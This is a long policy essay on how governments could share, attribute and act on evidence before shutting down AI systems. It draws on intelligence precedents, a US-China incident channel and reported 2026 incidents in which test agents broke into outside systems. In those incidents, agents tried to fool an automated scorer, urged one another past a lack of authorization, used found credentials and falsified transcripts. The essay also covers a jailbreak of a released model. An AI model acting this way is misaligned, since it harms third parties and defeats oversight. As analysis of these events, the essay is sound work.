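In the autumn of 2021, US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO allies in November. In early December, US officials gave the press an unclassified summary with satellite photographs and a forecast that up to 175,000 troops could take part. On January 22, 2022, Britain publicly accused Russia of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv and named a candidate.

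These disclosures were unusually generous, yet many recipients doubted the conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that the Americans had been right. French analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much and that it had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began on February 24 and had to leave overland.

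France and Germany could see the troops for themselves, because even commercial satellites had photographed them. They disagreed with Washington and London about what President Putin meant to do with the troops. The evidence of his intentions was the most secret, and Washington and London often shared their conclusions without revealing how they had reached them. At a State Department briefing on February 3, a reporter asked for proof that Russia was preparing a fake video as a pretext for war. The spokesman replied, in effect, that the declassified statement was the proof.

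Doubters had other reasons. Many remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003. Ukraine's own president complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic. Press reports had named February 16 as a possible date for the attack, but no attack came that day.

### What made the recipients believe

The Salisbury attack had already happened and left victims and samples, so a foreign laboratory could check the poison. The Ukraine warnings depended on Putin's intentions, which he could still change and which other governments couldn't verify with a laboratory test.

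The recipients' existing beliefs also mattered. In 2018, the British account fitted what most European governments already thought about Russia, including its suspected role in the 2006 poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London. In early 2022, French analysts reasonably thought an invasion would be irrational, and they read the military build-up as an attempt to apply pressure. Poland and the Baltic states distrusted Moscow more and needed less persuading.

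Governments also accepted weaker evidence when the consequences of acting were small. A country that expels a few diplomats can expect a similar expulsion in return. But acting on a forecast of war could mean breaking energy ties or moving troops, and an ally that did so would have looked foolish if no war came.

Several governments can check for themselves whether a model is able to attack a port, just as they could check for troops on the border. Whether a developer is hiding an escape, or a criminal group will use the model next week, is more like a question about Putin's plans. The recipients would probably accept evidence of the model's abilities but argue about evidence of what the developer or the criminals are doing or planning, and the urgency of a shutdown could depend on that disputed evidence.

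During the winter, the allies worked around their disagreement by preparing sanctions that would apply if Russia attacked. Governments that doubted the forecast could still agree on the response. The European Union adopted its first package on February 23, after Russia had recognized two breakaway regions, and a second two days later. Governments that doubt an AI warning could likewise agree in advance on what they would do if evidence from a particular server, log or victim confirmed it.

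### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China trust each other far less than the allies who shared intelligence on Salisbury. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal from talks in New York on September 20 for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the AI discussion as part of trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The White House announced the result late on September 25, at the end of President Xi's state visit, and Beijing published its version the next day.

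The two governments issued separate statements instead of signing one agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant sentences, which match closely:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
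| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference may be only stylistic. It could still cause trouble if one side later argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

Both texts leave larger questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an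 Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, neither text would have settled whether Washington had to report the incident.

Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. Huxiu identifies the main disagreement as who decides that something seriously threatens national security, and reports that China wants a reciprocal arrangement in which neither side sets the definition alone. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October 2 commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes an agenda for November. It says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to include and what happens to a side that fails to report. The channel could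 carry evidence for a joint decision once those last four points are settled. Until then, an official who receives an alert may not know whether the other side is asking for help, giving a courtesy notice or shifting the blame.

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes describes the channel as a way for either government to alert the other quickly about an incident involving its own models. That description does not cover an American agency that has secretly learned of an escape at a Chinese laboratory, and if the agency used the channel anyway, it would reveal to Beijing that it had a source there.

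Governments may also be wary of the talks because the other side can use them to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Without it, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to say as little as possible about an accident.

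Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention the channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" and that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as planned for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an outcome, a definition of an incident or a date for opening the channel.

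Washington has also limited what the dialogue can become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An incident channel can fit within that limit because each government would still decide for itself what to do with an alert. Washington might not accept a joint body that examined the evidence behind the alert.

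### Early access for one government

Testing models before release gives the US government better evidence about American models than any incident channel. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare* argued that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. Intelligence agencies can take part in the testing, and the National Security Agency reportedly tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.

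In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell from public documents which tests officials run, which agencies see the results or whether anyone may share them with an ally. If testers found a serious danger on the third day, the US government could know about it for almost four weeks before other governments could examine the released model. If the developer canceled the release, other governments might never be able to examine the model.

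Most governments do not have the access they would need to test a system like GPT-6.2 Astra themselves. Britain is partly an exception, because its AI Security Institute tested the model and British officials could compare the results with anything Washington told them.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of the tests would help a developer train a model to pass them, and the results could include working attacks. But the US government could publish its rules for sharing results without publishing the results themselves. For example, it could promise to tell certain allies within two days when a model fails a test in a named category, and to let their experts rerun that test on American machines. The allies would not receive the weights or the attack, but they would no longer have to rely on an American summary.

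### Who would have to take the evidence on trust

The decisive evidence about most of the AI systems that governments worry about would originate in the United States or China, because the leading developers are there.

| Situation | Likely first holders of the evidence | Who would have to trust them |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased American model escapes its controls | The developer, then Washington | China and nearly all US allies |
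| An unreleased Chinese model escapes its controls | The developer, then Beijing | The United States and everyone else, apart from what their agencies learn secretly |
| Someone steals a model's weights | An agency that is watching the thief, or the developer | Governments with no access to either |
| A group plans an attack with a public model | The agency that intercepted the plan | Everyone else, though they could test the model themselves |
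| A model attacks a foreign company | The victim and its government, together with the developer | Few governments, if the victim shares its records |

The last two situations are the most promising for a joint decision, because part of the evidence lies outside the developer's country. The first two are the hardest. If the United States suspended an unreleased American model and asked China to halt a similar one, China would have to trust an American account of a model it had never seen. If the United States accused a Chinese developer on the basis of a secret source, China could examine the model but not the evidence behind the accusation, and other governments might not be able to examine either.

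A country like Belmar, which uses foreign models but has no leading developer and little foreign intelligence, would be in the weakest position because a shutdown would cause it much disruption and it would have to rely on others to tell it why the shutdown was needed. Belmar might accept an ally's word for a two-week suspension that spares its hospitals, as two dozen countries accepted Britain's word in 2018. For a permanent closure, it would have good reason to insist that its own experts see the evidence, even if they had to read it in a guarded room in another country's capital.

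## Establishing which system caused an incident and who controls it

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model had taken them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said it could be either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. In fact, the attack came from agents that OpenAI had been testing internally with some safeguards off, and OpenAI did not yet know that they had attacked anyone. A government that wanted to stop the attacker that day would not have known which system to shut down.

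### Four questions

To attribute an incident, investigators have to answer four questions:

1. Which machines carried it out?
2. Which model was running on them?
3. Who developed that model?
4. Did a person direct it, and if so, who?

The machines used in an attack are usually the easiest part to find. A victim's logs show the addresses that commands came from, and the cloud company behind an address knows which customer rented the machine. But the first machine in the trail may belong to someone innocent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from a test application they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. Police following the trail would have reached that customer first.

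The best evidence of which model was running is the provider's log of requests. If the log shows a request for a particular command seconds before that command reached the victim, there is little doubt about which model produced it. When no provider comes forward, investigators can give several candidate models the same task and compare their code and wording with what the attacker left behind. This works poorly if one developer has trained its model on another model's outputs, because the two models' outputs will be similar.

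Suppose investigators initially put the chance that the attacker was a well-known commercial model at 40 percent, an imitator trained on that model's outputs at 20 percent, and another model at 40 percent. They then find that the attacker's code matches the commercial model's style. The commercial model would produce such a match 95 percent of the time, the imitator 60 percent, and other models 2 percent. The match nearly rules out the other models but leaves a 24 percent chance that the imitator was responsible. If officials suspended the commercial model on this evidence, they would have about a one in four chance of stopping the wrong system.

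Investigators who identify the model can usually identify its developer, but the developer may not control the copy that did the damage. Someone could have stolen the weights, or downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it. The developer's logs would then contain no record of the attack, but the record would also be missing if the developer had deleted it. An admission by the developer is much better evidence, because companies rarely admit to attacks that their systems did not carry out.

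Whether a person intended the attack is the hardest question to answer from outside. A criminal may have ordered it, or a user may have set an innocent task that the model pursued by criminal means, and the evidence on the victim's servers could be the same in both cases. Investigators need the instructions the model received, along with account and payment records. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omitted the specific prompt its researchers had used.

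Even a complete record of human instructions may not be enough to establish what caused an incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack, but the agents influenced one another through an improvised message board. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorization. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

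### The July 2026 incidents

Three organizations disclosed that models under test had acted against outside systems. They discovered this in quite different ways.

| Incident | Who noticed first | First known activity | Model identified | Victims reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July 9 | July 20 | Hugging Face, then also accounts on four other services |
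| Anthropic's past test runs | Anthropic, when it searched its records | January | July 24 for three incidents, August for a fourth | Three organizations, then more in the fourth incident |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests | The institute's security team | July 25 | From July 28 | People and organizations targeted in 19 actions, with no resulting harm found |

A developer's denial is weak evidence that its system did not cause an incident, even when the developer is sincere. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face's announcement, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. If officials had asked OpenAI that day whether its models were responsible, it could honestly have said it had no evidence that they were.

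The connection emerged three days later. After an internal alert on July 19, OpenAI examined an account on an outside storage service that the agents had been using and found Hugging Face credentials there. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. During its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The credentials alone might have been a coincidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name and the shared storage account made coincidence very unlikely.

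Because Hugging Face had the server name, police might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without OpenAI's help. Identifying the model would have been much harder. An internal research model did most of the damage, and only a few OpenAI staff had used it, so outsiders had no sample of its work to compare with the attack.

OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs for weeks before anyone put them together. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led staff to the hacking test, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not see why the agents' messages mattered.

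OpenAI's account then changed several times. On July 21, it first attributed the incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", and named Hugging Face as the only outside victim. A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more in other tests. On August 26, it reported that the research model had driven most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated one of the exploits and copied some private data. A government that acted on the July 21 statement would have identified the right developer but had little idea which model was mainly responsible.

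The explanation of the agents' purpose changed too. OpenAI first said they were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' purpose affects any forecast of further attacks, because agents that are only looking for answers have less reason to continue once they have them.

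The three investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove nonpublic information from their report, but they wrote that it had withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not question the research model, and agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. Their work is a valuable check on what the agents did and why, but it was not designed to confirm OpenAI's account of which outsiders the agents had harmed.

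In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese and wrote, "This would be an international crisis." That seems plausible. The match came only four days after Hugging Face's announcement because two companies were willing to compare stolen credentials. If the developer had been in China, American officials would have had to ask Beijing for the records, perhaps through the planned US-China incident channel, and then decide how to interpret a refusal.

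In Anthropic's case, the developer identified the system responsible before the victims knew that anything had happened. Anthropic began its first search on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the affected organizations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Attribution took about a day once the search began, but that was three months after the earliest incident. All these findings depended on Anthropic's willingness to search and publish.

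In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that their reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task. This correction did not change the attribution, but it made the models look more dangerous.

AISI was running the tests itself, so it did not need disclosure from a developer. On July 28, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute ended every run of the test within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs, which had involved seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

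An outsider could easily have misidentified the system responsible. OpenAI reported on August 4 that GPT-5.6 Sol had used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The token was for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub's records would have shown one account, even though two developers' models had used it. Something similar happened inside OpenAI on July 19, when a second research model found and used keys and code left by agents from the earlier attack. Investigators who assume that one account or one set of tools means one attacker can blame the wrong model or miss one.

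Several systems can also be mistaken for one. Irregular, the testing company whose misconfigured environment connected Anthropic's models to the internet, told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that one incident involved several of its customers. To the site's owner, attacks by several companies' models may have looked like the work of one persistent intruder.

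### How long governments took to name cyberattackers

When the suspect does not cooperate, attribution takes much longer. Three large cyberattacks led to joint accusations by groups of governments:

| Attack | Starting date | Joint attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine | June 27, 2017 | February 15, 2018 | 233 days |
| Microsoft Exchange, break-ins at thousands of email servers | March 2, 2021, when Microsoft disclosed the attacks | July 19, 2021 | 139 days |
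| Viasat, sabotage of a satellite internet network | February 24, 2022 | May 10, 2022 | 75 days |

Even the shortest delay is more than five times as long as a two-week suspension. But these figures measure when governments chose to speak publicly, and some officials had reached a conclusion much earlier. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya in 2017. According to SecurityWeek, documents leaked a month before the joint accusation showed that the CIA had reached the same conclusion with "high confidence". Microsoft linked the Exchange attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group on the day it disclosed them, more than four months before the governments did.

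Part of the delay therefore comes from agreeing on wording, finding partners and deciding what to do next. Britain, the United States, Denmark and several other countries accused Russia over NotPetya within 24 hours of one another, according to Maurer (2018), which suggests they had coordinated beforehand. The Australian Government (2018) based its judgment on advice from its own agencies and consultation with the American and British governments.

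Governments may have attributed the Viasat attack more quickly because it came about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, which gave them an obvious suspect with a clear motive. They were also already imposing sanctions on Russia and had little left to lose by accusing it. Three cases are too few to show that joint attribution is getting faster.

Britain's statement on the NotPetya cyberattack, quoted by The Washington Times (2018), separates a technical finding from a political one. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". The government then judged that the Kremlin was responsible, citing the assessment and "the broader context". Governments could attribute an AI incident in the same way, with safety institutes identifying the model and ministers judging who was responsible. Other governments could accept the first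 finding but dispute the second.

### Whether an accuser must publish its evidence

In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Britons, Chinese and Russians, agreed that accusations that states had committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". A later group repeated this in 2021. The wording is not legally binding, and it does not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it.

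In May 2018, Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, stated the British position that international law does not oblige a state to publish the information behind an attribution. The United States had taken a similar position in 2016. China and Russia, which are often accused, have argued that accusers should produce proof.

Britain can accept the UN wording and still keep its evidence secret if showing it to allies counts as substantiation. Critics object that allies are the easiest to convince. Publication lets neutral governments and independent experts look for mistakes, and makes bad-faith accusations harder to sustain. Britain's best reply is that a duty to publish would protect the most careful attackers, because a government that could detect them only through a secret source would have to stay silent or lose the source.

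Governments can release the technical details that defenders need while withholding how they identified the people responsible. They can also publish later. In October 2020, more than three years after NotPetya, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others, in an indictment far more detailed than the 2018 statements.

AI incidents may require less secrecy, because a victim can publish its own records without exposing a spy. On July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's full report, Hugging Face released a technical account with code and evidence from its systems. Governments with no intelligence on OpenAI could read it, but they would still have needed OpenAI's records to establish which model had acted and what instructions it had received.

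How much evidence an accuser needs also depends on the accusation. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only in certain circumstances, such as when it directed or controlled that conduct. Suppose a model from a developer in Corrin attacks ports in Arden. Arden can ask Corrin to suspend the model by showing that the model carried out the attack, without claiming that Corrin's government ordered it. The European Union did something similar in 2021, when it said that the hackers behind the Microsoft Exchange attacks had operated from Chinese territory and urged China to act. The United States and Britain blamed the Chinese state more directly.

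### Whether attribution can wait

Officials should arguably stop a dangerous system first and decide later who is to blame. The British institute did this in July, when it ended every run before it knew which models had misbehaved, although only two of the seven had. That was sensible because the institute controlled all the machines and would lose only some research time if the stop proved needless.

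Stopping every suspected system costs much more when hospitals and banks depend on those systems. The earlier 2 percent threshold for a $20 billion suspension assumed that officials had identified the right model. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that model A carried out an attack, 25 percent that B did, 15 percent that C did, and 10 percent that something else did. If each suspension costs $20 billion, the probability of another attack must be above 4 percent to justify suspending A. The threshold rises to 8 percent for B and about 13 percent for C.

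If officials put that probability at 10 percent, they should suspend A and B immediately and leave C running while they investigate. They need at least a rough attribution to decide which models to suspend, but they do not need to be sure which one caused the incident, and suspending a model that did not cause it can be the right decision. Better evidence would let them restore A or B sooner.

Officials can assign blame later, but they need to know where the copies of a model are before they can tell whether a shutdown would work. Even if they have identified the right model, the developer may not control the copy causing the harm. Ordering the developer to shut the model down would cut off hospitals that use its service, but it would not stop criminals running stolen weights or people who had downloaded an open-weight model.

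When a person is directing the model, closing accounts or making arrests may do more good than a suspension, because a criminal who loses access to one model can switch to another. If agents attacked without anyone asking them to, suspending the model deals with the cause more directly, provided officials also find closely related models. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but on July 29 it found and stopped another version from the same family.

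A hasty shutdown order could also take away tools that investigators need. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. At the time, Hugging Face suspected that an open-weight model was one of two possible sources of the attack, so an order covering every capable open-weight model could have taken away the model it was using to reconstruct what happened.

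Shutting down the right model can also destroy evidence. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, which reduced the danger but prevented Wijk and colleagues from testing how it would behave under other conditions. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without such access, officials may never learn whether they stopped the right system. A suspension order could allow investigators to run the model on isolated machines, with the original logs and instructions preserved.

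## The suspicion that a safety claim hides another motive

Even when investigators have identified the right system, other governments will ask why the accuser wants it stopped. A shutdown can send a developer's customers to its competitors, slow a rival country's military, or give officials leverage over a company they are quarreling with, so the safety claim may be a pretext. An accuser with such a motive may still be right, since a government can resent a company whose model really is dangerous. But the accusation is weaker evidence, because the accuser might have made it even if the model were safe.

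### How an interest weakens a claim

Suppose officials in Belmar think there is a 5 percent chance that a model from Corrin is dangerous. Arden, whose developers compete with Corrin's, then claims that it is. Belmar thinks Arden would make this claim 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the model would be dangerous in 50, and Arden would make the claim in 45 of them. It would also make the claim in 570 of the 950 where the model was safe. Only 45 of the 615 claims would be correct, so Arden's claim raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

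If the same claim came from a country with no AI industry and no quarrel with Corrin, Belmar might expect a false alarm only 5 percent of the time. The probability of danger would then rise to about 49 percent. The two accusers are equally good at noticing danger, but the likelihood ratio is 18 for the disinterested country and 1.5 for Arden. Renewing a suspension for three months required a probability of 12 percent in the earlier cost example, so only the disinterested country's claim would be enough to justify it.

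Arden can do better by releasing evidence that others can check, such as a test that Belmar can rerun. Belmar then depends less on Arden's honesty, though Arden may have picked its most alarming result. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are unrelated, a state that runs fifty tests on a safe model has a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Belmar should therefore ask for the results of every test Arden ran.

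A government that cites safety when it stops one of its own leading developers should normally be more believable, because its economy bears much of the cost. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 gained little credibility this way, because the government and the company were already in open conflict.

### The launch and the order of June 12

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, traces the conflict to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. The company wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

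On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, a program whose vetted members use the company's models to find and repair software flaws. Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), people close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch.

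Two days later, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* adds that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

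At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need an export license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Officials and people close to the company gave Axios and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) very different accounts of that Friday:

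| | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours that morning asking the company to withdraw Fable | The government called at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes |
| Company's response | It brushed off the concerns and said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was away at a retreat | There was no retreat, executives were in touch within 15 minutes, and nobody refused to fix anything |
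| Seriousness of the jailbreak | It opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos | It exposed a few simple flaws that other models also find |
| Other companies' models | None reached the level of Mythos | Several could do what the jailbreak had made Fable do |

Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If so, officials had some evidence that the developer would not contain the danger, which is one of the four findings behind a shutdown order. No recording or transcript of the calls appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

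### The evidence behind the order

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It accepted that the jailbreak worked but called it narrow, and said no tester had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

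Anthropic published fuller results on June 30. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

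If those results are right, the demonstration gave almost no evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous, because ordinary models would have produced it too. But Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests. A narrow jailbreak can also suggest that wider ones exist, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Officials could reasonably have worried more about what the next jailbreak would unlock than about the flaws in Amazon's report.

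By its own account, the government did more checking than Anthropic's first statement suggested. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency to examine Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded users could get past the safeguards. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, denied that a phone call had led to the order. He attributed the order to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler confirmed the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. He also said CAISI, the American safety institute within the Commerce Department, carries out the department's assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily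 strong.

The reason for the order was also unclear. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported on June 15. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited a rule on military intelligence in a defined set of countries but barred nearly all foreigners, and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributed the order to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

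These reasons could all be true, since a jailbreak matters more if foreign spies are likely to use it. But they call for different remedies. Better safeguards could deal with the jailbreak, while unauthorized access to Mythos would call for tighter control of its users. A foreign government deciding whether to copy the order would have needed to know which problem it was meant to solve.

### Senator Warner's report of an NSA test

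The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a hearing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. He cited much more alarming evidence, saying the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

An unnamed US official later gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said the model identified some vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours during a joint exercise by Anthropic and intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner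 in *The Economist*, wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats.

Finding a weakness is very different from breaking in, and no public test report shows which occurred. Even a break-in would be evidence about Mythos, which only vetted organizations could use. To justify withdrawing Fable from the public, officials also needed to show that its users could get past its safeguards and reach the same abilities. Amazon's report is relevant to that question, but public descriptions of it do not establish such broad access. The two pieces of evidence make a stronger case together than either does alone, but the government has not published evidence that connects them.

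### What outside experts thought

More than 100 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. The group was led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, and included people at Nvidia and Adobe, according to SC Media. They wrote that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had deprived defenders of their best tools. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

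These experts had interests too, since many used such models in their work and Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic. But the government could have tested their central claim, that other models could do the same things, and answered it in public.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks. She thought export control was a poor tool because it kept allies from using the models to defend themselves. Others had less sympathy for Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

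### Whether the order was a pretext

The conflict with the Pentagon gave the administration a motive other than safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion when he wrote, after the order, that each passing day proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out of its building. The order also did not cover OpenAI's leading models. Officials said that these were below the level of Mythos, but published no comparison. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness.

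Other facts fit a real security concern better. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a false alarm, although it also sells its own AI models. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company to face restrictions. The controls also lasted only 18 days, which would be a short time for an attempt to ruin a company.

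The public evidence does not settle whether the order was a pretext. One plausible explanation is that officials were sincerely alarmed and acted more harshly because they already distrusted the company. A senior official told Fox Business that the calls with Anthropic had created a lack of trust. If so, the order was not entirely a pretext, but a company on better terms with the White House might have been given a week to fix the same flaw.

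### How allies reacted

Many allied officials objected more to losing access than to the claim of danger. On June 17, at the G7 summit in France, President Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognized the risks of such models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). A European Commission spokesman said a solution should not be "discriminatory against partners" (Al Jazeera, *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but warned against relying too heavily on one supplier.

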